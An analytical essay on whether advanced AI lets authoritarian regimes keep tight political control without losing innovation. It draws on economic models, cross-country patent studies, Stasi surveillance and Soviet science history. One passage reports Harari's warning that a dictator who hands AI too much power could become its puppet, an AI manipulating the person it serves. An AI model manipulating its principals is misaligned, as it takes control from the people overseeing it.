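# Does advanced AI remove the authoritarian trade-off between political control and innovation?

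## What is the trade-off, and how might AI remove it?

In 1946 Stalin's government put the physicist Yulii Khariton in charge of designing the Soviet atomic bomb, although he was Jewish, had a Cambridge doctorate and a mother living in Jerusalem, and was the son of a man Lenin had exiled. The secret police kept a representative in every nuclear plant to watch the scientists, and people wrote letters denouncing Khariton. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), says that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, protected his Jewish scientists only because they were useful.

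The control-innovation trade-off is the claim that tighter political control leaves a country with fewer inventions, less accurate information, or both. Many authoritarian rulers, meaning those whom voters cannot remove in free elections and who restrict organised opposition, have faced some form of this trade-off. They want weapons, growth and an accurate picture of their own country. Much of this has come from independent innovators, the researchers, firms and institutions that choose their own problems and can act or speak without the ruler's permission. The freedom that makes them productive also lets them criticise, organise or leave.

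Political control can cost a regime both inventions and information, and a regime can suffer one loss without the other. Losing inventions means lower research productivity, which is how much useful discovery a country gets from its scientists and money. On 10 November 1937 Stalin's police executed Lev Shubnikov, a 36-year-old pioneer of low-temperature physics, on false charges of treason. A few years later, when Stalin wanted an atomic bomb, he loosened control over physicists and gave them resources, comfort and a little academic freedom, according to Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist*.

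Information is harder to get in this way. Holloway describes Beria visiting the plutonium plant and asking the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how anyone could know that the metal in front of them was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel its warmth. Beria answered that someone could have heated it, and walked off when Alexandrov suggested that he stay the night and see that it did not cool. The plant was working, but Beria could not check what his experts told him. Rulers have the same problem with whole populations. Repression makes people hide their views, so the ruler no longer knows how much support or danger there is. Political scientists call this problem the dictator's dilemma, and they use the term preference falsification for stating in public a view one does not hold in private.

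Politicians and scholars described the trade-off long before the current wave of AI. In *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a speech given in Paris in the mid-1980s, US Secretary of State George Shultz said that most closed societies already locked up their photocopiers, and he doubted that they would do much to improve information technology. He said their leaders faced an "agonizing choice": either allow the freedoms that technological advance requires or risk falling further behind the West.

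The political scientist Samuel Huntington called this trade-off the "king's dilemma", according to Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025). Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* summarises his 1996 argument that censorship, repression and corruption keep a regime in power but stifle invention, while free movement and free information help invention but strengthen people who might bring the regime down. Scholars still dispute how large the effect is and what causes it. Chatham House and Asialink have both published the argument that China escaped the dilemma by combining firm political control with selective economic openness. If that is right, the trade-off had weakened before advanced AI arrived, and AI cannot be the only cause of whatever innovation China now shows.

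### The AI terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a large language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and then performs language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An AI agent uses tools, creates files, takes actions on the web or passes tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

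A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build frontier models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers depend on the company's willingness to keep serving them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. This matters a great deal to a ruler who distrusts foreign suppliers, and the loss in quality has been modest. Open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by less than a year in November 2025, according to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

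Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Bengio and colleagues still class it as hypothetical. Definitions differ on how capable a system must be. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) require a system to at least match the top tenth of skilled adults in many different kinds of mental work.

In automated research, AI systems do some or all of the work of human researchers. A physicist who has an AI agent write the code for an experiment has automated part of the work. Under full automation, AI would also choose the question, run the experiment and judge the result. The difference matters to a ruler because partial automation still relies on a physicist who can refuse to cooperate, leak information or emigrate.

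### The claim that AI favours closed regimes

Many people now assume that AI helps autocracies more than democracies because autocracies can deploy it without institutional oversight or public accountability. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) describe this reasoning, but do not accept it, in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. Three writers or groups of writers have made more specific versions of the argument.

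In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes democracy and dictatorship as rival systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions across many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, concentrating them was inefficient because nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well. Harari says this is one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

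He argues that AI lifts that limit because it can process enormous amounts of information centrally. Machine-learning systems, which learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, improve as the data grow, and a state that ignores privacy can collect more. If a state made DNA sequencing compulsory and gathered everyone's medical records in one central store, he suggests, its medical researchers would have an immense advantage over those in countries that keep such records private. So the wish to concentrate everything in one place, which he calls the "main handicap" of authoritarian regimes in the twentieth century, might become their decisive advantage in the twenty-first.

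Harari explains how the centre could process more data faster, but he assumes that the data are true and does not explain who would think of the right questions to ask of the DNA database. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) challenges the assumption about the data. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic will doctor it, and citizens who fear the censor will keep quiet. A system that learns from their records learns the distortions too, and autocracies have few open critics to point them out.

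Harari has also changed his emphasis. In 2018 he thought that AI would "probably always obey its human masters". In a later interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he still thought that replacing party officials with AI might make Soviet-style systems superior, but he now warned that a dictator who gives AI too much power could become its puppet. He said that autocrats have usually had more to fear from their own subordinates than from democratic revolutions, and that where one person decides everything, a manipulator needs to influence only that person.

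Ian Bremmer, a political analyst who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes about the stability of regimes more than their performance. About twenty years ago he drew a J-shaped curve relating a country's openness to its stability. Consolidated autocracies are stable because they are closed, and mature democracies because they are open. The curve dips in between, where countries are most likely to break down.

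Bremmer (2025) argues that technology can change the shape of the J curve. In his account, the early internet shifted power towards citizens, and mass data collection then shifted it back. He expects the spread of AI to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile, flattening the J into a shallow U. Later, if a few actors consolidate control over the most advanced models, the curve could become an inverted J, with closed systems more stable than open ones.

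Bremmer offers this as a scenario, without measurements, and much of it depends on that consolidation. He sees a way out if decentralised open-source models prevail, and he cites engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The short lag of open-weight models is some evidence that this way out is still open. But a secret police force can download an open-weight model as easily as a Taiwanese activist can, so the short lag doesn't settle much. A stable regime also need not be inventive, so Bremmer's closed systems could be secure and still fall behind, as Shultz predicted.

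Bullock, Hammond and Krier start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the powers of the state and society roughly balance. Outside the corridor is either an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, or a despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to suppress society. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

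Bullock and colleagues see several sources for the push towards despotism. Governments can only regulate what they can measure, and AGI would let them measure far more, in real time. Monitoring would become cheap. An AI model could watch every camera feed continually, whereas police now look through the footage after someone reports a crime. Governments could then punish small offences that they used to overlook. Machines could also replace officials. Bullock and colleagues expect this to reduce principal-agent problems, in which people acting on another's behalf pursue their own ends. They count that as a gain for democratic government, but a dictator would welcome it just as much. They conclude that very few people would end up making the decisions unless someone deliberately builds in decentralised control.

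They take the opposite danger as seriously. Citizens and private groups could use AI to hide what they do, through financial structures, ways of communicating or false identities that ordinary analysis cannot penetrate. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than any state could follow. Their account therefore doesn't predict that the state wins, but it does help explain why the trade-off protected people at all. They cite Van Noort, who argued that factory employment made democracy more likely by making mass protest both more likely and more costly to suppress. Rulers who needed workers had to bargain with them. The same reasoning would apply to scientists, so a ruler who could get the science from a machine would have one less reason to bargain.

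### What it would mean to resolve the trade-off

People who say that AI resolves the trade-off could mean that political control no longer harms innovation, that it does less harm, or that the harm shifts elsewhere. These outcomes are very different for a ruler.

If AI removed the trade-off, a regime could tighten control as far as it liked without losing inventions or information. Harari (2018) goes further and argues that concentrating information and power would become an advantage.

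It is more plausible that AI will shrink the trade-off than that it will remove it. In the Spotmedia interview, Harari recalls that the Securitate, the secret police of communist Romania, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height and still could not keep track of everyone. Phones, cameras and AI analysts could do that work with far fewer people, though they would still need some. A smaller trade-off can be enough for a ruler who only wants to stay in power, but it may not be enough for one who wants to keep up with rivals. AI speeds up research in open countries too, so their lead could stay as large as before.

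The trade-off could also move to at least three other places, one of which is the ruler's relationship with AI developers. The engineers who train a regime's models understand them and the ruler does not, so the ruler is in roughly the same position as Beria, who had to rely on scientists who understood the plutonium better than he did.

Censorship models can also depend on foreign data. Farrell describes a study by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, who took 10 million posts from the Chinese social media service Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. Self-censorship had distorted the Chinese data so much that adding more of it barely improved the model. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved it significantly.

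Even with AI surveillance, a regime may also depend on the people who carry weapons. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime that can spot every dissident still needs people to coerce them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Whether such a move benefits the ruler depends on who can then refuse to cooperate. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay and watch than a whole scientific community, but each engineer can do more damage by leaving.

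### Four conditions

For the cost to disappear, all four of the following would have to be true.

1. AI can do research that used to need independent people. Speeding up work that obedient scientists already do well would not be enough. The AI would have to supply what independence supplied, including the unwelcome idea that nobody ordered.
2. The regime can have such AI without depending on people it does not control. Those people might be a foreign company that can cut off access, chip makers abroad, or its own developers. An open-weight model removes the first dependence, but only at the level of that model, and the frontier keeps moving.
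3. AI gives the ruler true information about citizens and officials. Both have reasons to mislead, and officials often supply the very records from which an AI would learn.
4. Controlling the AI does not spoil it. A regime will want its models to avoid forbidden subjects and never to help its opponents. If those restrictions also make a model worse at science, or worse at delivering bad news, the old trade-off returns inside the machine.

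The conditions can fail separately, with different effects on the trade-off. If AI does the research well but only a foreign supplier can provide it, the second condition fails and the regime depends on that supplier for innovation. If AI can do only part of the research, the first condition is only partly met and the trade-off shrinks. A failure of the fourth would do the widest damage, because a regime would probably use the same few models as both researchers and informants. Even if all four conditions held, the regime would only have become able to keep tight control without losing innovation. Whether it would then reach lock-in, a point after which who rules is very unlikely to change, also depends on other things, such as wars, successions and quarrels within the elite.

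## Why would political control slow innovation, and does it?

Whether AI can remove the trade-off between political control and innovation depends on what causes it. Economists and political scientists have proposed that the incentives of rulers or inventors can discourage innovation, that rulers can pass over capable people, and that knowledge can fail to reach those who could use it. AI that did researchers' work would help with some of these problems but not others.

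### The ruler's fear of losing power

Many rulers have not welcomed new technologies, even though these usually make a country richer and so increase tax revenue. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain this with the political replacement effect, a ruler's motive to block a technology that would strengthen rivals or weaken the ruler's hold on power.

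Their main example is nineteenth-century industrialisation. The tsar and the Russian elite at first opposed even railways, and the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Austria-Hungary's rulers came to see them as carriers of "the dreaded revolution". By 1913, Russia's industrial output per head was only 20% of Britain's 1900 level, while Germany's was 85%. Russia began to industrialise in earnest after it lost the Crimean War. Unrest in the new industrial towns followed, and then the 1905 Revolution, so the elite's fears were justified.

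Acemoglu and Robinson argue that powerful groups block a technology when they fear losing power as a result. They reject the older theory that monopolists and other interest groups do so to protect their income, because a group strong enough to block a technology could instead allow it and take a share of the gains, provided it kept its power. British landowners kept their power, and they supported industrialisation although it lowered the value of their land. A ruler who fears losing power can't be won over with a promise of compensation, because once he has lost power nobody has a reason to keep the promise.

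In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a free technology that multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1. Citizens then decide whether to overthrow him. The cost of overthrowing him is uncertain. It averages μ, his incumbency advantage, if he has adopted the technology, and γμ if he has blocked it, where γ is at least 1. The larger γ is, the more new technology erodes his position.

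Citizens gain no extra output by overthrowing a ruler who has already adopted the technology, so they overthrow him only when the cost of doing so is below zero, meaning that they would be better off without him anyway. He survives with probability ½ + μ. If he has blocked the technology, overthrowing him brings it in, because a new ruler always adopts it. Citizens then overthrow him whenever the cost is below the gain, α − 1, and he survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Both probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1. The ruler weighs his chance of survival against the output he would be taxing, so he blocks the technology when ½ + γμ − (α − 1) is larger than α(½ + μ).

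As an invented example, suppose the technology raises output by 5% (α = 1.05) and the upheaval halves the ruler's advantage (γ = 2).

| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Survival if he blocks | Survival if he adopts | Survival if he adopts × 1.05 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 50% | 52.5% | adopts |
| 0.2 | 85% | 70% | 73.5% | blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 105% | adopts |

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers with no advantage over their rivals adopt a new technology because citizens are likely to remove them if they don't, while rulers who can't be removed adopt it because they have nothing to fear. Rulers who are fairly secure but could still lose power block it. They place the nineteenth-century United States in the first group, Britain and Germany, with their entrenched landowners, in the second, and Russia and Austria-Hungary in the third.

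If the technology raised output by 30% instead of 5%, the ruler in the middle row would adopt it. A foreign threat also discourages blocking, because a backward country is more likely to be invaded. Income from land or minerals makes blocking more likely, because a ruler who loses power loses that income too.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, tighter control does not always mean less innovation, and a perfectly secure dictator has no reason to block it. The historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Acemoglu and Robinson already knew which countries had industrialised when they judged how secure each elite was.

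### The inventor's fear of losing the business

The risk of expropriation, a government's seizure of private property, weakens inventors' incentive to innovate. In an authoritarian regime, no court or parliament can reliably stop the ruler from taking over a company that has become very profitable or influential. People who expect this will invest less, keep their businesses small or build them abroad, even if the ruler never seizes anything.

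The idea belongs to a body of work that won Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the 2024 economics prize. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the prize, describes the work's central claim as the view that institutions, above all political ones, shape the wealth of nations, and uses it to explain why poor countries do not simply copy rich ones.

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey accepts part of this. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he writes that Chinese firms without legal protection have to use money they could have spent on research to build political alliances. But he also points out that the Soviet Union and China both grew fast for decades without secure property rights. Insecure property may slow innovation, but a country can grow for a long time before this matters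 much.

### Loyal subordinates and able ones

Able subordinates are more useful to a ruler but also more dangerous, a problem known as the loyalty-competence trade-off. The ruler therefore fills important posts with those least able to do the work.

"Dictators and Their Viziers", by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, formally models the trade-off between loyalty and competence. According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, it was the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. A vizier, the ruler's closest adviser, has to decide whether to defend the ruler against a plotter or betray him. An able vizier is better at judging which plotters would succeed, and so when to change sides. Weak rulers, who have the most to fear from treason, therefore prefer mediocre viziers.

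Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives another explanation for dictators' preference for mediocre subordinates. In his model, a subordinate does a job such as running economic policy and also chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. A mediocre official has more reason to keep the present ruler in place because he may have no other prospects, whereas an able one can expect the next ruler to want him too.

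These models concern people close enough to the ruler to bring him down. A laboratory physicist commands no troops, which may be why Stalin could tolerate able physicists while a secret police chief watched over them. The damage to research would then come mostly from ministers and directors who owe their posts to loyalty and cannot tell a promising project from a hopeless one. Nobody has a good estimate of how large that damage is. Sonin himself calls the work a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), saying that it gives a rough idea of how things work and is often impractical for precise estimates.

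### Searching for new methods and improving known ones

Frey's general thesis, set out in *How Progress Ends* (2025), rests on the difference between searching for new methods (exploration) and improving and scaling up known ones (exploitation). Centralised bureaucracies are good at exploitation. When a country is behind, its planners can see which factories and machines the leading countries use and direct money and engineers towards building the same. At the frontier there is nothing to copy, so a country needs many people trying different things, most of which fail.

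Political control would slow innovation mainly because planners lack information. Frey, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that planners could process data well enough but could not gather the local knowledge that only people on the spot have. Soviet planners coped with standardised production, but when technology became uncertain they had no benchmark for judging a factory's performance, so they could not tell a failed experiment from laziness.

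Most of his cases outside the Soviet Union and China are democracies. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones because manufacturers and suppliers coordinated closely, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. When computing moved from hardware to software, the same coordination crowded out new firms. Western Europe grew quickly after the war by adopting American mass production, but had run out of American methods to adopt by the 1970s. French planners could set sensible targets while progress was predictable, but they could not keep up with the computer revolution.

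The harm Frey identifies therefore comes from centralisation, which tends to be severe in authoritarian regimes but also occurs in democracies. He worries about the United States too, where large firms have used lobbying and non-compete clauses to keep out challengers, and Japan stagnated despite having free elections. The weakness of his thesis is that it is easy to fit to events afterwards. Any country that slows down can be said to have had institutions unsuited to the new technology, and it is hard to say in advance which technologies will reward exploration.

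### What the cross-country studies found

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1940s that free criticism and the open exchange of ideas, which democracies protect, help knowledge grow. Economists now use the term "Popper hypothesis" for the claim that democracy causes innovation.

Democracies produce more innovation than autocracies, but they also tend to be richer and better educated. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010 to compare changes in patenting in countries that became democratic with changes over the same years in countries that did not. This difference-in-differences analysis found no direct positive effect of democracy on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

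Wang, Feng and colleagues dispute this in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*. They studied patent and trademark applications in 132 countries from 1980 to 2017, using a different statistical method that relies on past values of the variables to separate cause from effect, and concluded that democracy does promote innovation.

In *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) suspected that democracy affects innovation indirectly. They tested two routes, one through market institutions such as property rights and sound courts, and the other through the free flow of information, which they measured with a press freedom index. They measured innovation by the patents that the US patent office granted to 121 countries from 2000 to 2010. They estimated that a country moving from −6 to 6 on a democracy scale that runs from −10 to 10, roughly from autocracy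 to democracy, would gain about 5.9% more patents through freer information and about 1% through market institutions. They could not distinguish the market effect from zero.

That is mild evidence that censorship reduces a country's inventions more than insecure property does. But the direct association between democracy and patents in the same data was negative, and the indirect gains offset only about 16% of it, so the data don't show that democracy raises patenting on balance. They also cover only eleven years, a short period in which few countries change regime.

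Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per head by about 20% in the long run. If Gao and colleagues are also right that democracy has little or no effect on patenting, most of that gain must come from things that patents do not record, such as more investment, better schooling or wider use of existing methods.

The largest measured effect comes from academic freedom, which is much closer than elections to what an independent innovator needs. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a researcher's right to choose problems, work without outside control and teach according to their own opinions. The paper matches an expert-built index of academic freedom with patent records for 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a typical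 difference between observations, was associated with 41% more patent applications two years later and 29% more citations five years later.

Being inventive might lead countries to grant more academic freedom. Audretsch and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting each country's current academic freedom from its past academic freedom, or from its level of liberal democracy, and using only the predicted part. The estimated effect on applications then ranged from 37% to 61%.

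These checks are weaker than they look. A country with good schools and a capable state in 1950 probably still had both in 1960, so past academic freedom may reflect the same hidden causes. Using liberal democracy as a predictor works only if democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom, which Yoon and colleagues' theory contradicts. The result is also in some tension with Gao and colleagues, because if democracy brings academic freedom and academic freedom brings 41% more patents, some of that gain should have appeared when countries democratised.

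China is hard to reconcile with the estimate. It scored below 0.25 on the academic freedom index in 2021, while South Korea, Australia and the leading science countries of Europe and North America averaged above 0.75. Yet China is among the top filers of patent applications.

### Informers at home and spies abroad

Comparisons within one country avoid many of these difficulties, and East Germany offers an unusually good one. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

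*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Berlin decided nearly all policy for the whole country, but each Stasi district office chose how to watch its own territory, so these counties had the same laws but could have very different numbers of informers. The study uses only the part of the difference that came from each district's general strategy, and follows residents through a household survey from 1990 to 2010.

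An average East German county had 0.38 Stasi informers for every 100 people. In counties with 0.14 more (one standard deviation), residents later earned 84 euros a month less, spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to become self-employed. Their trust in strangers was about a tenth of a standard deviation lower. Less education accounted for much of the economic loss. People who grew up where there were more informers also took less interest in politics and were less likely to vote. Lichter and colleagues count this as damage, but it would have served the Stasi's aims.

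The evidence on patents is much thinner, too thin to rely on. The first version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), reported that a higher density of spies also caused fewer patents per head. The 2019 version does not include patents among its outcomes, and the abstract of the final article, by Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), does not mention them. Lichter and colleagues also measured all of these effects after the Stasi had gone. The results show that surveillance left people less trusting and less enterprising in a market economy, which makes it plausible that it hurt invention earlier, but the study did not measure research under the regime.

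The Stasi also spied abroad, and that spying had the opposite economic effect. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied 189,725 items of information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. They used each item's keywords to assign it to an industry, then compared the flow of information into each industry with changes in the East-West gap in total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

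East German industries that received more stolen information caught up more with West German productivity. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The industries might have caught up for some other reason, so in their 2017 working paper they also checked whether the spying affected the gap between West Germany and other rich countries. They found no effect, as one would expect if the stolen information helped only the East.

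East Germany's spying looks like a success for a regime that wants inventions without independent inventors, because the inventors lived in West Germany and the regime didn't have to deal with them politically. But the gains were limited. The working paper puts the average productivity gap with West Germany at 189% in 1989, even with the spying. In electronics, the gap was 416%, and would have been 562% without spying. Espionage also displaced some of East Germany's own research. The gains were larger in industries that were already close to the West German level, probably because a factory needs good engineers to use a stolen design.

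### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they count different patents. Yoon and colleagues counted patents granted in the United States, while Audretsch and colleagues counted applications filed in each country, which also reflect how attractive that country is as a market. Governments can inflate domestic counts too. Frey reports that Chinese officials flooded the registries with low-value filings to meet patent targets. In other cases, patent counts can understate progress. East Germany's spying made its industry more productive but reduced the country's own patenting.

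Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because rulers choose how much control to apply. A government that badly needs inventions may loosen control, as Stalin did with his physicists, and the data then show looser control in a country that is behind. The Stasi likewise chose where to put its informers, and places with more of them appeared slightly more trusting than others before Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties.

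Catching up to the technological frontier requires different things from leading it, and most studies average over both. Of the 156 countries that Gao and colleagues studied, only a few were near the frontier in any given year. If Frey is right that control does little harm to countries that are catching up, the worldwide average effect could be near zero even if control greatly slowed innovation in the leading countries. This would reconcile Gao's null result with Frey's history, but it is a guess, and none of these studies has tested it directly by comparing free and unfree countries at the frontier alone.

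The studies also examine different freedoms. Elections, a free press, academic freedom and freedom from informers tend to go together, but a ruler can grant one without the others. The case that elections alone raise patenting is weak. The case for academic freedom and the free flow of information is better, though the estimates are uncertain. This helps an autocrat, because letting scientists choose their own problems is safer for him than holding free elections.

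### Which mechanisms AI could change

Automated research would matter most for exploration. A state laboratory with enough AI systems could run many unorthodox projects at once without employing unorthodox people. Frey doubts that current models can supply the new ideas. Even if they could, someone in the hierarchy would still have to fund projects that sound wrong and tolerate their failure.

AI could also ease the loyalty-competence trade-off. A mediocre but loyal minister with a very good AI adviser may perform about as well as an able minister, and the adviser, unlike an able minister, has no career to pursue under the next ruler. The main risk of disloyalty would then come from the people who build and run the adviser, because their competence is much harder to do without.

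AI does less to reduce the fear of expropriation. A machine owns nothing that the state could take, so a government-owned AI would keep inventing even if the ruler seized every successful firm. But turning an invention into a product still takes factory owners, suppliers and investors, who have as much to lose as before. Private AI companies have more reason to fear expropriation than most, because their product is both useful and potentially dangerous to the state.

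The replacement effect does not depend on who makes the invention. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, there is no inventor and the technology is free, yet the ruler in the middle of the table still turns it down. If an AI designed a cheap way for citizens to communicate in secret, or an industry that would enrich the ruler's rivals, he would have the same reason to refuse it as if a human had invented it.

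AI could still alter the ruler's calculation by changing how secure he is. One of Acemoglu and Robinson's explanations for the upheaval is that new technology makes the ruler less sure where threats will arise. A ruler who knows which regions are rebellious can concentrate his soldiers there. After rapid industrial change, the threat might come from anywhere, so he has to spread them thinly. Surveillance that quickly found the new trouble spots would lower γ and make innovation less threatening to him. If it made him completely secure, he would have no reason to block innovation.

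Partial security could have the opposite effect. In the example above, a ruler with no advantage adopts the technology, but he would block it if he had a modest advantage. Surveillance that moved him from the top row of the table to the middle row would make the country less innovative, even if its machines were producing more inventions than ever.

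## What does the Soviet record show?

Lenin admitted early on that most of Russia's specialists did not approve of the Soviet regime, but said that "without them we cannot build communism" (quoted in a 2016 New Statesman review of Simon Ings's history of Soviet science). Over the next seventy years, he and his successors tried many ways of getting inventions from people they did not trust. They put engineers to work in prison, protected physicists while an agronomist ruined biology, ordered factories to modernise, copied foreign computers, and considered running the economy through a computer network. Because one regime was behind all these approaches, their results are easier to compare than results from 150 countries.

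### Engineers in prison

The Bolsheviks needed engineers who had trained under the tsar, but suspected them of sabotage. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* describes how they accused these engineers of sabotage, locked them up and made them design weapons and industrial equipment. Russians call such a prison design bureau a sharashka. An early one held the aircraft designers Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitry Grigorovich. Their I-5 fighter flew in April 1930, and the government freed them the next year. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, developed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner between 1937 and 1941. Sergei Korolev, whose rocket later launched the first satellite, worked under Tupolev as a fellow prisoner after barely surviving the Kolyma camps.

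Engineers in the sharashkas, the Soviet prison laboratories, could not emigrate, publish or choose their own problems. The sharashkas were probably the closest any regime has come to having researchers' skill without the independence that usually goes with it. They worked well for aircraft because the police could measure a bomber's speed and range without understanding aerodynamics, and could reward engineers with freedom.

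But the bureaus relied on talent they had not produced. Tupolev had run his own design bureau for about fifteen years before his arrest. The secret police also killed people they could have used. In January 1938 they shot Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, who led the institute that developed the Katyusha rockets. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarises research by the historian Asif Siddiqi on scientists in the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. Forced labour seemed free to the secret police, so they sometimes arrested people in useful professions, such as geologists, to fill posts in mining.

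Prison science was worse where jailers could not test the results. The camps also had medical laboratories, and *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016), a study of declassified camp archives, argues that camp conditions distorted the laboratories' research because scientists had to produce work that pleased the administrators.

### Why physics escaped and biology did not

Stalin allowed his atomic physicists comfort and freedom, but he did not let them challenge the people in charge. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Peter Kapitsa, one of the country's best physicists, wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that Beria, who ran the project, was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa also wanted a cheaper Soviet route to the bomb instead of a repeat of the American one. He soon left the project, and he lost his institute in 1946.

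Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Beria let only a few people see such material and used it to check what his other experts told him, an advantage few rulers have. The project followed the American design for its first test, on 29 August 1949, although Khariton's team had a better one on paper. That design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, was tested in 1951.

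Physics nevertheless came close to an ideological purge. Some philosophers and Moscow physicists attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", meaning contrary to Marxist materialism, and planned a conference for March 1949 to condemn them. Officials cancelled it. Holloway retells a story in which Beria asked Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director, whether the two theories should be abandoned. Kurchatov replied that this would mean abandoning the bomb too. Stalin then told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, adding that "we can always shoot them later". The story rests on much later recollections, so the bomb is a likely but unproven reason for the cancellation.

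No comparable project protected biology. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, so breeders could remake wheat in a few years. This contradicted genetics, which he denounced as bourgeois. The police arrested his most eminent opponent, the plant breeder Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited himself. Institutes and universities across the country then dismissed geneticists. Lysenko kept much of his power until Khrushchev fell in 1964.

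A failed bomb test is obvious immediately, but a bad seed treatment fails slowly, on thousands of farms with different soil and weather. Lysenko gathered much of his evidence through questionnaires that farm managers filled in, and a manager who reported no improvement invited suspicion of sabotage. Poor testing is only part of the explanation, because Stalin also liked Lysenko's idea that a changed environment could remake living things.

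Protecting the physicists later caused the regime political trouble. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke in the Academy of Sciences in 1964 against the election of one of Lysenko's allies. In 1968 his essay calling for intellectual freedom appeared in the West, and the government removed him from weapons work. He became the country's best-known dissident, applying to politics the independent thinking the regime had needed from him in physics.

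### What a factory manager stood to gain

In *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), the economist Joseph Berliner traced the weakness of civilian industry, which had little to do with the police, to the choices factory managers faced.

A hypothetical factory has a plan for 10,000 washing machines a quarter. The director earns a large bonus for reaching the target and nothing for reaching 99% of it. To introduce a better model, he would have to stop the line for two of the quarter's thirteen weeks.

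1. The factory now makes about 8,500 machines, and the director and his staff lose their bonuses.
2. The new model needs a motor that is in no supplier's plan. The state allocates supplies long in advance, so the stoppage may drag on.
3. If the model succeeds, officials set its price close to its cost, and the factory earns little more than before.
4. If output rises, planners make the higher figure the starting point for the next plan. Economists call this the ratchet effect.
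5. If the director leaves the old model in production, he loses nothing, because the shops have no rival supplier.

Berliner wrote that under capitalism, besides Adam Smith's invisible hand, competition has an "invisible foot" that punishes firms for failing to innovate. Soviet managers did not face this pressure. Moscow ordered them to innovate, but their ministries set many targets at once and checked output most carefully.

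The organisation of Soviet research made matters worse. Cocks (1978), a study of Soviet attempts to organise innovation, quotes Berliner's complaint that research institutes were separate from the factories that were supposed to use their work. An institute could finish a project and collect its reward even if no factory ever produced the design.

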